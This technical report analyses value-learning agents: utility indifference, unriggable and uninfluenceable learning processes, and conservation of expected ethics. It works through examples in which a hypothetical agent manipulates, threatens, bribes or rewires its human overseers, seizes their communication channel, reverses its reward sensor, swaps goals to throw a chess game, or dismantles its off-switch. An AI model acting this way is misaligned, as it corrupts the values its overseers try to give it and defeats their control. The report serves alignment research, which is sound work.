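According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent with a switch for its values should not try to press the switch, should not try to prevent others from pressing it, and should want to keep it working. Compensation secures only the first two. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent might dismantle an off-switch if it needed the parts. It might also build other agents that lack the machinery for updating values.

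The agent also has no incentive to preserve what it will need for its future goals. Suppose it could raise its expected score under $u$ from 10 to 10.1 by burning supplies it will need under $v$. Its expected score under $v$ would fall from 4 to 0, but its compensation would rise from 6 to 10.1, so it burns them. Armstrong describes this as a feature of the set-up, since indifference requires it, but acknowledges that the behaviour may be undesirable.

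The same reasoning makes the agent put off things it will never do. If it could gain 5 points under $u$ today or 8 next week, it waits for the 8, even if it knows it will have switched to $v$ by then. Its compensation depends on what it would have achieved if the switch had failed, which includes the 8 points.

A reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that such an agent would let a saboteur change its values as readily as it would let its designers. The reply was that only certain processes, such as particular conversations with particular people, would trigger compensation, and the agent would resist any other change. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how the designers define those processes. An acknowledged weakness is that if the criteria for changing values are stupid, the agent will change its values in stupid ways.

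Strictly speaking, compensation doesn't enforce conservation of expected ethics. The agent's actions can still shift what it expects to value, but the agent is indifferent to the result, so it will choose between actions for trivial reasons. If asking Gory Gertrude saves it a hundredth of a point over asking Happy Harry, it asks Gertrude and comes to value death.

A compensated agent also has no incentive to learn. In the original Cake or Death puzzle, where the agent can't predict the answer, asking was worth 2 points and silence 1.5. A compensated agent gets 1.5 whether or not it asks, because the adjustment brings its total back to 1.5 whatever it hears. If asking lowered its score at all, it would stay silent and kill three people. Designers could add a separate incentive to learn, as Armstrong suggested for the constrained agent, but then the agent would no longer be indifferent.

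### Correcting the utility functions

Armstrong and colleagues propose an algebraic repair that makes any riggable learning process unriggable without changing the agent's options, so that no policy changes the utility function the agent expects to finish with. The designers choose a default policy and calculate which function the agent would expect to finish with if it followed that policy. They then correct the functions it can reach under other policies so that every policy gives the same expectation.

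Write $\bar e(h_m)$ for the function that the repaired agent should expect after history $h_m$. At the start, this is the function expected under the default policy $\pi$. For each action $a$ the agent could take next, the correction is

$$T(h_ma)=\bar e(h_m)-\sum_o P(o\mid h_ma,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_mao,\pi)$$

The sum is the function the agent would expect under the original process if it took $a$ and then followed the default policy. The designers add $T(h_ma)$ to every function the agent might reach after taking $a$, which brings the expectation back to $\bar e(h_m)$. They repeat this for each turn.

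This works well in the gridworld where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the default is to ask the mother, the expected function is $u_B$. Asking the father would give $u_D$, and adding the correction $u_B-u_D$ turns this into $u_B$. Asking neither parent would give an even mixture, which is also corrected to $u_B$. The agent goes straight for the money and scores 9.9.

Problems arise when an action doesn't determine which function the agent will adopt. In the paper's example, action $a$ makes the agent adopt a function $R$, while action $a'$ makes it adopt $R$ or $R'$ with equal probability, depending on an observation. If the default is $a$, the agent should expect $R$. Action $a'$ leads it to expect $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$, so the correction is $\tfrac12R-\tfrac12R'$.

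| After $a'$, the observation favours | Original function | Repaired function |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | $R$ | $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$ |
| $R'$ | $R'$ | $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$ |

The repaired functions average to $R$, as they should. But suppose $R$ counts the hours that hospital patients sleep, $R'$ counts the doses of pain relief they receive, and the observation is a nurse's answer. If she says that sleep is what matters, a robot with the repaired function loses half a point for every dose a patient gets. It would withhold pain relief even when this improved no one's sleep, and would give up an hour of sleep to prevent four doses. It would do this although the nurse didn't object to pain relief and neither of the original functions penalizes it.

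This result holds beyond the example. Let $p$ be the credence in $R$ that the agent expects under the default, $q$ the credence it expects after some other action, and $c$ the credence it actually reaches. The repair replaces $c$ with $c+p-q$. If the evidence could settle the question either way, $c$ will be 0 or 1, and any difference between $p$ and $q$ will make a weight negative in one of the two cases. If $p=0.5$ and $q=0.6$, an agent that learns that $R$ is wrong gives it a weight of −0.1.

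The choice of default makes a large difference. If asking the nurse is the default, her answer needs no correction. A robot that settles on $R$ without asking then gets $\tfrac12R+\tfrac12R'$ instead, and no weight is negative.

### The methods compared on Cake or Death

The sophisticated version of Cake or Death is a useful test. In it, the agent knows that its programmer would say "cake" but keeps even credences unless it asks.

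| Method | What designers must supply | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting actions | Candidate functions, and credences that match its predictions when the evidence is sound | Bakes the cake, whether or not it asks |
| Compensation | The process that may change its values, and estimates of its score before and after | Has no preference about asking, and causes three deaths if it doesn't |
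| Algebraic repair, asking as default | The full learning process, the agent's prior, and the default | Bakes the cake, whether or not it asks |
| Algebraic repair, silence as default | The same | Causes three deaths, even if it has heard "cake" |

The restricted agent does well because of how its designers set its credences. Everitt and Hutter expect their construction to extend to spoken advice. A sound answer is certain to be "cake", so the agent must start out certain of $u_c$. When silence is the default, the repair instead turns the function the agent would have after hearing "cake" back into the even mixture, under which three deaths are still worth 1.5.

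Compensation gives the weakest guarantee about what the agent will learn, but it requires the least in advance. The other two methods require the candidate functions before the agent starts work, and algebraic repair also requires a rule for every history that might occur. With compensation, the designers can choose the new utility function when they send the signal. Designers who think they may change their minds could therefore have reason to accept an indifferent agent.

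## Which forms of coercion and manipulation the constraint rules out

Conservation of expected ethics limits what an agent can expect to conclude about values. It places no direct limit on how the agent treats the people who supply the evidence, so whether it protects them from threats and tricks depends on how those acts change the agent's expected credences.

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to its owner's home or office and doesn't know which he wants. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning*, which discusses robots that learn what a person wants while working with him, uses this case to show the danger of defining the correct utility function by what the owner says. Under that definition, the robot will force him to say "home delivery" if it can, because the trip to the office uses more energy.

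Suppose a delivery to the right place scores 10 and a delivery to the wrong place scores 0, with 4 points deducted for any trip to the office. The robot takes the owner's answer as final and thinks a polite question is equally likely to get "home" or "office". Asking politely then has an expected score of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. If the robot could raise the probability of "home" to $s$, the expected score would be $6+4s$, so it has a reason to push the owner towards answering "home".

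### Coercion, manipulation and biased questions

Most recent accounts of coercion start from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version. Under it, the robot coerces its owner if it wants to keep him from saying "office", it credibly tells him that it will make this answer worse for him than the alternative, and he avoids the answer partly for that reason. A threat he defies isn't coercion on this account, because it didn't work. Direct force isn't coercion either, because it doesn't operate through his choices, although older writers counted it as coercion.

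Bribes have the same structure as threats, since both attach a consequence to an answer. Philosophers usually separate them by comparing the worse of the two outcomes with a baseline. A passer-by who refuses a robber ends up hurt, which is worse than normal, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who turns down a free holiday is no worse off than normal, so the salesman has made an offer. Most theorists say only threats coerce, though some believe certain offers can too.

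The baseline for telling a threat from an offer can be hard to pick. Suppose the robot washes the dishes every evening and says it will stop unless the owner says "home". This is a threat compared with what he has come to expect. Under Alan Wertheimer's test, which compares refusing with how well off the owner ought to be, it is an offer if he has no right to clean dishes. The robot's designers don't have to settle which it is, because the constraint depends only on whether the proposal makes "home" more likely, and it does in either case.

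Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into those that describe it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One version of the first idea defines manipulation as hidden influence. This covers a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are rarely hidden. *Interpersonal Manipulation* criticises what it calls the most influential account, that manipulators try to get people to violate what the manipulators themselves regard as norms of belief, desire or emotion. Philosophers who write about free will also use the word for the much more drastic act of reprogramming most of a person's mind.

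The robot's questioning is biased if it chooses whom, when or how to ask because it expects that choice to favour one answer. This needn't involve coercion or manipulation. For example, the robot might wait to ask until the owner is tired, without doing anything to tire him.

### Acts that push the answer one way

Armstrong lists ways an agent that learns by asking questions could get the answers it wants. It could choose its respondents, or question them when they are particularly tired or alert. It could ask leading questions, or exploit words that it and the respondent understand differently. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

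Suppose the delivery robot expects to hear "home" with probability 0.5 if it asks the owner politely. The probability is 0.95 if it threatens him, 0.8 if it bribes him, 0.7 if it asks "You don't want to lug a parcel back from work, do you?", and 0.65 if it asks late at night, when he tends to agree to whatever is least trouble. If it seizes the channel and plays a recording of him saying "home", the probability is 1. Since the robot takes each answer as final, these probabilities are also its expected credences in the home function. Every act except the polite question violates the constraint, because its expected credence differs from 0.5.

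The constraint rules out asking late only if the robot can predict which way doing so will shift its credence. If it knows only that tiredness makes the owner erratic, and thinks a late question is as likely to raise the probability of "home" to 0.65 as to lower it to 0.35, its expected credence is still 0.5. The constraint therefore allows the late question, even though the owner's answer may be a poorer guide to what he wants.

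Armstrong's list also includes a case in which every answer could be honest and nobody is under pressure. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can pull a lever to divert a train, which then kills someone. In another, the person has to push someone in front of the train. The cases are formally similar, but people tend to react to them differently. If an agent's programmers expect it to generalise from simple examples, it can choose the example that will lead to the rule it wants. Suppose nine people in ten approve of pulling the lever and two in ten approve of pushing. An agent that adopts whatever rule the next person's answer suggests has an expected credence of 0.9 in "it is right to sacrifice one person to save several" if it asks about the lever, and 0.2 if it asks about pushing. The constraint rules out choosing the example this way, although doing so is neither coercion nor,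 on most accounts, manipulation.

Designers can comply with the constraint by forbidding such acts or by changing what the agent concludes from them. Suppose the correct function depends on where the owner wanted the parcel that morning, and the robot knows how he reacts to threats. If he wanted it at home, he will say "home". If he wanted it at the office, the threat will still make him say "home" nine times out of ten. The probability of "home" is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, as before, but hearing it now raises the robot's credence in the home function only to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If he says "office" despite the threat, that credence drops to 0. The probability-weighted average of the two credences is 0.5, the same as the robot's initial credence, so the threat satisfies the constraint.

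However, the robot no longer has a reason to make the threat, because it would learn so little from the answer. Threatening the owner is worth 5.3 points, compared with 8 for asking politely. The constraint protects the owner by making a coerced answer nearly useless to the robot, though it doesn't prohibit coercion.

Leading questions need the same treatment, because there may be no neutral wording. A surgeon has to give either the survival rate or the fatality rate, or put one of them first. If one wording gets "yes" 70% of the time and another 40%, the constraint requires the agent's expected credence to be the same for both. The agent can do this by treating a "yes" to the more flattering wording as weaker evidence.

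### Acts that leave the average unchanged

In 2016, Armstrong concluded that conservation of expected ethics wasn't enough to rule out manipulation. He considered an agent that assigns equal probability to two utility functions and learns by questioning people. It could ask nothing, ask casually, or ask emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people to give one of the two answers at random, or a robot that predicts each person's answer and rewires them to give the opposite one. All five options satisfy the constraint.

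If the owner was equally likely to say "home" or "office", reversing his answer leaves each with probability 0.5, so the constraint allows it. The constraint excludes reversal at any other odds. For example, if he would have said "home" with probability 0.7, he will now say it with probability 0.3. Random rewiring can satisfy the constraint at any odds, because the robot can give "home" the same probability a polite question would have given it.

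The agent may have a reason to do such things. *uninfluenceable agents*, a post on learning processes whose outcome the agent cannot affect, points out that an agent may randomise its own preferences as a kind of artificial learning if the real process is slow or incomplete. Suppose the delivery robot's owner is in a meeting, and the robot loses 1 point by waiting to ask him. Delivering to his home without asking is worth 5 points, and waiting is worth 8 − 1 = 7. If the robot's learning process lets a coin toss settle its values, the toss is worth 8, because the robot immediately becomes certain of one function or the other. Its expected credence is 0.5 in all three cases.

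Judged by what the owner wanted all along, the toss is a bad idea because it gives the robot the wrong function half the time. The robot averages (10 + 0 − 4 + 6)/4 = 3 points over the four combinations of wish and toss, which is fewer than if it had gone to his home without learning anything. In Cake or Death, the agent had a reason to ask because it could score more, on average, once it was certain, and certainty from a coin toss gives it the same benefit.

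In a sharper example from Armstrong and colleagues, the agent reverses its goal. A coin toss decides which side the agent will play in a game of chess. On heads, it plays white and gets a utility function that scores 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and gets the opposite function. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two functions without changing which side it will play.

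By the agent's own estimate, it has a 0.5 probability of ending up with white's function whether or not it makes the swap, so the learning process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent will always have the function that rewards a win by its opponent, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win 40% of its games by playing properly, and we ignore draws, leaving the functions alone is worth 0.4, while swapping them and resigning is worth 1.

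The average doesn't show this because the coin determines both the agent's side and its function. The swap moves the agent's credence in white's function from 1 to 0 if the coin lands heads, and from 0 to 1 if it lands tails. Stronger conditions, including the conditional constraint, exclude the swap because they apply to each result separately.

An agent can make a similar reversal in its reward sensor. Everitt and Hutter's action test checks the agent's predictions of its reward against its credences about which function is correct. Suppose two functions are equally likely, and one scores the resulting state 1 while the other scores it 0. The agent rewires its sensor to report 1 as 0 and 0 as 1. It still expects each report with probability 0.5, so the action passes. But the agent treats the reports as accurate, so it will always become certain of the wrong function. The swap would fail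 the test if the credences were unequal. In Everitt and Hutter's toy model, similar asymmetries usually ruled out a sensor that reversed the sign of the reward.

Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some permitted actions distort the reward. They argue that the agent won't choose them, because tampering takes deliberate effort and, by their theorem, gains the agent nothing. They add that altering a signal can never make it more informative. The reversed sensor is just as informative as the original, though, since anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. Their theorem also covers only a single action, whereas the chess player gains from the swap because it still has a game to play afterwards.

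*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* argues that learning processes with these loopholes generally stop being unriggable if the agent can get extra information. Suppose the delivery robot can look at the owner's calendar, which is equally likely to raise the probability that he would say "home" to 0.6 or to lower it to 0.4. If the robot asked him politely when the probability rose and tossed a fair coin when it fell, its expected credence in the home function would be (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. If it instead reversed his answer when the probability fell, its expected credence would be 0.6. Both plans violate the constraint on whole policies, so a process that allows them is riggable. A hint about how the coin would land would likewise make the chess player's process riggable.

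A designer can't rely on the constraint to prevent every form of manipulation. If the odds of the robot's coin always matched its current credence, the robot couldn't shift its average credence by looking at the calendar, but it could still toss the coin instead of asking.

### Honest answers obtained by force

Random rewiring and reversed sensors give the agent bad evidence. The constraint also permits coercion that produces good evidence. Suppose the owner refuses to answer half of all polite questions, for reasons unrelated to where he wants the parcel. When he refuses, the robot delivers to his home for an expected 5 points, so a polite question is now worth (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 points.

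The robot could instead lock the owner in the lift and refuse to let him out until he shows it his message telling the shop where to send the parcel. The message is equally likely to say "home" or "office", so the robot's expected credence stays at 0.5. This is coercion by Nozick's conditions, and by Wertheimer's too if the owner has no reasonable choice but to give in. It still satisfies the constraint, and it is worth 8 points to the robot. The robot will therefore lock him in unless both utility functions subtract at least 1.5 points for doing so.

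The same is true of coercion by people. A court can threaten a witness with jail for refusing to testify and still favour neither side. Coercion biases evidence when it rewards a particular answer, and a demand for the truth doesn't do that if there is a way to check the answer. The constraint also permits the robot to read the message on his phone while he sleeps, which is neither coercion nor, on most accounts, manipulation.

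Soon after listing his five options, Armstrong split the problem of value learning into three aims. The agent should want to learn. Its learning should be unbiased, meaning that it doesn't try to push what it learns towards a particular goal. Armstrong identified this second aim with conservation of expected ethics. The agent's learning should also be safe, meaning that the way it learns doesn't cause it to harm the world. An agent can meet this last aim and still be dangerous if its values are bad.

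By this classification, an ordinary value learner wants to learn but is neither unbiased nor safe. The compensated agent, which neither gains nor loses when its values change, is safe in Armstrong's sense, though he thought problems with its counterfactuals might undermine its safety. It has no desire to learn, and its learning can be biased. The robot that locks its owner in the lift wants to learn and is unbiased, but it isn't safe. Armstrong expected another of his designs to have the same weakness, and thought its designers would need to teach it safety-conscious values early.

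He also imagined an agent that might achieve all three aims. It would be an oracle, a system that only answers questions, sealed off from the world and trying to learn what people would value if it didn't exist. Its isolation would make it safe, and its focus on what people would value without it would make it unbiased. A designer could include either feature without the other.

### Persuading someone whose expected belief doesn't change

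A designer might try to protect people by also applying conservation to their beliefs, so that no action could change what the agent expected a person to end up believing. This would still allow considerable influence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and starts with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows all this.

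If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits. If the investigation reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and also points to guilt with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. The probability of an incriminating result is

$$0.3\times 1+0.7\times\tfrac{3}{7}=0.6$$

After such a result, the judge's credence in guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. She is then indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor prefers. After any other result, her credence is 0 and she acquits. Her expected credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her prior credence, but she convicts 60% of the time.

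No investigation could get convictions more than 60% of the time. The bound on how often an agent can talk itself into something also applies here, so a credence that starts at 0.3 can reach 0.5 with probability at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate. She is right 70% of the time, as she would have been if she had acquitted everyone, because she now convicts all the guilty defendants and an equal number of innocent ones.

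Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that conservation is the only limit Bayesian rationality places on what the judge's credences could be after an investigation. Any set of credences whose weighted average is 0.3 can result from some investigation. Whether the choice of investigation harms her depends on what the prosecutor wants. A prosecutor who, like the judge, wanted the right verdict would do best to reveal everything, for the same reason that the agent in Cake or Death gains by asking.

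Philosophers could disagree about whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. The influence isn't hidden, since the judge knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selecting accurate information might itself be manipulative.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants the parcel at home if it is going to rain. He thinks the chance of rain is 30%, and will say "home" if he comes to think it is at least 50%. The robot can choose how to check the weather, so it can do what the prosecutor did. The owner will say "home" 60% of the time if the robot designs the forecast to get that answer, 30% of the time if it gives him a perfect forecast, and never if it tells him nothing. His expected belief about rain is the same in all three cases, so a rule that conserved only his beliefs would let the robot choose any of them.

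Conservation of expected ethics applies to the robot's credences instead. If the robot takes his answer as final, the three ways of briefing him give expected credences in the home function of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the constraint rules out letting the robot choose among them. If the correct function depends on whether it will actually rain, the robot expects a credence of 0.3 in all three cases and has the most to gain from giving him the perfect forecast. But if the robot already knows its utility function and just wants him to approve a purchase, its credences about values won't change, so the constraint doesn't limit how it persuades him.

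Requiring the owner's beliefs to satisfy conservation of expected evidence wouldn't protect him from threats and bribes, either. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes influencing people through information from influencing them through incentives, such as payments and threats of violence. An owner who says "home" to avoid being hurt can still know that he wants the parcel at the office.

The table shows whether conservation of expected ethics rules out each act. In every row except those on chess, the sensor and the weather, the robot takes the owner's answer as final, and its expected credence in the home function would be 0.5 if it asked politely.

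| Act | Expected credence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening the owner to make him say "home" | 0.95 | Excluded |
| Bribing him to say "home" | 0.8 | Excluded |
| Asking a leading question | 0.7 | Excluded |
| Asking when he is tired and likely to say "home" | 0.65 | Excluded |
| Asking when he is tired and unpredictable | 0.5 | Permitted |
| Seizing the channel and playing "home" | 1 | Excluded |
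| Rewiring him at random, with even odds | 0.5 | Permitted |
| Rewiring him to say the opposite | 0.5 | Permitted, but only at even odds |
| Swapping goals before the chess coin toss | 0.5 in white's function | Permitted |
| Reversing a sensor's 0 and 1 | 0.5 in each function | Permitted, but only at even odds |
| Forcing him to reveal what he really wants | 0.5 | Permitted |
| Designing a forecast to make him say "home" | 0.6, against 0.3 with a perfect forecast | Excluded if his answer is final |
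| The same forecast, if the weather decides which function is correct | 0.3 | Permitted |

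## Letting the world, not the agent's history, fix the values

The chess swap, the coin toss and the random rewiring all satisfy conservation of expected ethics because it restricts only an average. Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property that rules out such acts. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct utility function depends only on the environment, so the agent's actions can reveal the function but not determine it.

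### From histories to environments

Two causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, show the difference. In an ordinary learning process, the policy determines the actions and the environment determines the observations. The actions and observations make up the history, and an arrow runs from the history to the utility function, so there is a path from the agent's policy to its utility function. In an uninfluenceable process, the arrow into the utility function comes from the environment instead. The history still affects the score, because the utility function evaluates the history, but there is no path from the policy to the function itself.

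For this to work, the environment has to include more than the agent's physical surroundings. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, notes that from the agent's perspective, what its user really wants is essentially part of the environment.

Let $\eta$ be a rule that gives the probability of each utility function being correct in each environment. The agent sees only its history, so it can't apply this rule directly. But its prior $\xi$ lets it work out how likely each environment is given that history, and it can average over them. A learning process $\rho$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi$ if there is some $\eta$ such that, for every utility function $u$ and every complete history $h_n$,

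$$P(u\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(u\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. The agent's choice of policy doesn't affect which environment it is in, so conservation of expected evidence applies to its credences about the environment. Whatever policy it follows after a partial history $h_m$, its later credences in $\mu$ average to its present one. Averaging both sides of the definition then gives

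$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,P(u\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi)\,P(u\mid\eta,\mu)$$

The policy $\pi$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The theorem helps here because the designers have made correctness depend on something the agent's actions don't change. It couldn't help with the child who wanted a cookie, because asking was part of what made taking it wrong.

### Parents who agree, and parents who might not

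Suppose the child choosing a career knows that its parents agree, and thinks they are equally likely to favour banking or medicine. Let $\eta$ make $u_B$ correct if both would say "banker" and $u_D$ correct if both would say "doctor". Hearing "banker" from either parent rules out the environment where both would say "doctor", so the child becomes certain of $u_B$, as its learning process requires. The process is uninfluenceable, and by asking, the child only learns which environment it is in.

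Now suppose all four pairs of answers are equally likely. The process is still unriggable, because each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", but the child can influence it. To show this, suppose some rule $\eta$ did produce the child's credences, and consider the environment in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", two equally likely environments remain. The father would say "banker" in one and "doctor" in the other. The child is now certain of $u_B$, so the probabilities that $\eta$ gives to $u_B$ in these two environments must average to 1. No probability exceeds 1, so both must equal 1, including the one for the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". But if the child asks its father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning gives $u_D$ probability 1 in that environment.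 The functions $u_B$ and $u_D$ can't both have probability 1, so no such rule exists.

The same contradiction follows even without equal probabilities. Any chance that the parents would disagree, even one in a million, makes the process influenceable. It remains unriggable if the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely.

A designer can repair the process by changing what the child concludes. If the parents would disagree, $\eta$ now makes each function correct with probability one half. If all four pairs of answers are equally likely, hearing "banker" from either parent raises the child's credence in $u_B$ to (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 rather than 1.

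Armstrong and colleagues also ran their gridworld with all four pairs equally likely. The standard agent learns to ask its father, who is one square away, and then fetch the money or the stethoscope. The trip takes three turns, so it expects a score of 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. The comparison agent, for which the correct function is whatever the mother would say, walks to her. That takes five turns and scores 9.5 or 0.5, an average of 5.0.

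The standard agent seems to do slightly better, but only because it scores itself by its father's answer. By the mother's, its results are much worse:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Standard agent fetches | Score on the mother's function |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Banker" | "Banker" | Money | 9.7 |
| "Banker" | "Doctor" | Stethoscope | −0.3 |
| "Doctor" | "Banker" | Money | −0.3 |
| "Doctor" | "Doctor" | Stethoscope | 0.7 |

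The average is 2.45. The agent would have averaged 4.9, twice as much, by asking nobody and going straight to the money, which scores 9.9 or −0.1 by the mother's function. It does worse because it follows the father's answer, which in this run has no bearing on the mother's. If the parents always agree, his answer reveals hers, and both agents learn to ask him and score 5.2.

The researchers chose to count the mother as correct. If they had chosen the father, the standard agent would have been right every time. The run therefore shows that an unriggable agent will use whichever source is easier to consult, even if the designers care which one it uses.

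### How the conditional constraint compares

The conditional constraint from 2015 requires conservation of expected ethics to hold given any fact that doesn't depend on the agent's action. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss how this constraint relates to uninfluenceability, so the comparison below is this report's own derivation.

The conditional constraint forbids the chess swap because, given that the coin lands heads, swapping changes which function is correct. It forbids the delivery robot's coin toss for the same reason. Given that the owner would say "home" if asked politely, the home function is correct with probability 1 if the robot asks, 0.5 if it tosses a fair coin, and 0 if it rewires the owner to say the opposite.

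More generally, suppose a process is uninfluenceable, and let $h$ be any fact about the environment. Given $h$, the probability that $u$ is correct is

$$\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid h,\xi)\,P(u\mid\eta,\mu)$$

This doesn't depend on what the agent does, so every uninfluenceable process satisfies the conditional constraint for facts of this kind.

For the converse, let $h$ be a full description of one environment. If the agent's action never affects which function is correct given such a description, then correctness depends only on the environment, and we can write the probabilities as $\eta$. The agent must also form its credences by ordinary Bayesian updating, averaging $\eta$ over the environments its history leaves open. With this requirement added, the conditional constraint amounts to uninfluenceability.

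The constraint has to apply to what is correct, not to what the agent has learned. Suppose both parents would say "banker". A child that asks will end with a credence of 1 in $u_B$, and a child that stays silent will end with 0.5, but $u_B$ is correct in both cases. A rule that held the learned credence fixed in each environment would require both children to end with the same credence, so asking could never teach the agent anything it wouldn't have learned otherwise. Armstrong's equation avoids this because the agent supposes $h$ throughout. Even the silent child is certain of $u_B$ when it supposes that both parents would say "banker".

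An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, similarly describes uninfluenceability as being unriggable "in all background info about the universe", though it defines the property in slightly different terms. It also connects influence, as opposed to rigging, with the mixed-statement version of Cake or Death, which led Armstrong to the conditional constraint. In an earlier comment on Armstrong's comparison, Ryan Carey suggested a parallel with medical trials, in which unriggability resembles a treatment with no average effect and uninfluenceability resembles one with no effect on any individual. These differ because a drug that cures half its patients and harms the rest can have an average effect of zero.

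Neither condition rules out honest answers obtained by force, since locking the owner in the lift doesn't change where he wants the parcel.

### Matching an unriggable process to an uninfluenceable one

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, Theorem 4, which seems at first to make the stronger condition unnecessary. For any unriggable process, there is a matching uninfluenceable one, possibly with a different set of environments and a different prior. Both priors give every observation the same probability after any history and action, and the agent's average utility function after any complete history is the same in both processes. The new set can always be the set of all deterministic environments, each of which fixes what the agent would observe after each sequence of actions.

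These two things determine how well each policy scores, so an agent's best policy is the same under both processes. This does not show that an unriggable agent is as safe as an uninfluenceable one, because the utility functions needed for the match pose a problem.

For the child with four equally likely pairs of answers, no rule that chooses between $u_B$ and $u_D$ can work, as the contradiction above showed. The theorem gets round this by using new functions. The paper gives two versions:

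| What the parents would say | Correct function, first version | Correct function, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" | $\tfrac32u_B-\tfrac12u_D$ | $2u_B$ |
| One of each | $\tfrac12u_B+\tfrac12u_D$ | 0 |
| Both "doctor" | $\tfrac32u_D-\tfrac12u_B$ | $2u_D$ |

If the mother says "banker", the child can't tell whether the father would agree, so it averages the first two rows, which correctly gives $u_B$ in either version. But nobody would choose these functions on purpose. In the first version, a child whose parents both favour banking should assign negative value to success as a doctor. In the second, a child whose parents disagree should not care what happens. Because the child hears only one parent's answer, its behaviour doesn't reveal any of this.

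Sometimes the match also requires odd environments. Suppose the parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose to follow, and both answers are then revealed. The child then knows which of the four environments it is in, so averaging can't remove the contradiction. The proof adds twelve environments that Armstrong and colleagues call impossible, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. All sixteen are equally likely, and the effects of the impossible ones cancel out, so every observation keeps its proper probability.

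The same construction accounts for the swap in the chess game. The coin actually lands the same way whether or not the agent swaps the functions, but the construction needs two more environments in which the swap changes how the coin lands. White's function is $u_W$, and black's is $1-u_W$.

| How the coin lands | Probability | Function the match requires |
|---|---|---|
| Heads either way | 0.25 | 0.5, whoever wins |
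| Tails either way | 0.25 | 0.5, whoever wins |
| Heads without the swap, tails with it | 0.25 | $2u_W-\tfrac12$ |
| Tails without the swap, heads with it | 0.25 | $\tfrac32-2u_W$ |

The agent is indifferent to the result of the game in the two environments that could actually occur. Its goals come entirely from the other two, in which the coin responds to the swap. Its behaviour is still the same, because swapping and then resigning scores 1.5 in one of the environments where the coin responds and 0.5 in one that could occur, for an average of 1. Leaving the functions alone and winning 40% of the games averages 0.4, as before.

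The theorem shows that we can describe the same bad behaviour as that of an uninfluenceable agent if we allow utility functions that nobody intended and a coin that reacts to the agent's decision. This doesn't make the inversion harmless. The new description keeps every probability the same but omits the fact that the coin would have landed the same way whatever the agent did. The stricter definition in *Uninfluenceable learning agents* allowed designers to redescribe an environment only if the new description matched the old one on what would have happened under other actions. Under that definition, an agent isn't uninfluenceable if it can randomise its utility function instead of waiting for a person to confirm it.

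### What would have been written in the envelope

A designer can make an influenceable process uninfluenceable by changing what counts as the answer. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with three instructions to a new agent. The first is to maximise the utility function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago. This is uninfluenceable, because the agent can find out what the function is but can't change it. The second is to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour's time. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write the function itself. The third is to maximise the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. This is also uninfluenceable, because although the agent can still write its own function, it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

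The general construction needs a default policy $\pi$, such as staying switched off. For each environment, the designers ask what the original learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy:

$$P(u\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(u\mid h_n,\rho)$$

The agent's actual actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so $\eta_\pi$ depends only on the environment. The agent then forms its credences by averaging over environments as before. This construction works for any learning process, however riggable. The comparison agent in the gridworld is an example, with walking to its mother as the default policy.

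Suppose the delivery robot's default is to ask its owner politely when he comes out of his meeting. Tossing a coin no longer gives the robot any information about his answer. It now values a toss at the 3 points that following the coin really earns and waiting at 7, so it waits. Threatening him is also a poor way to learn how he would have answered a polite question.

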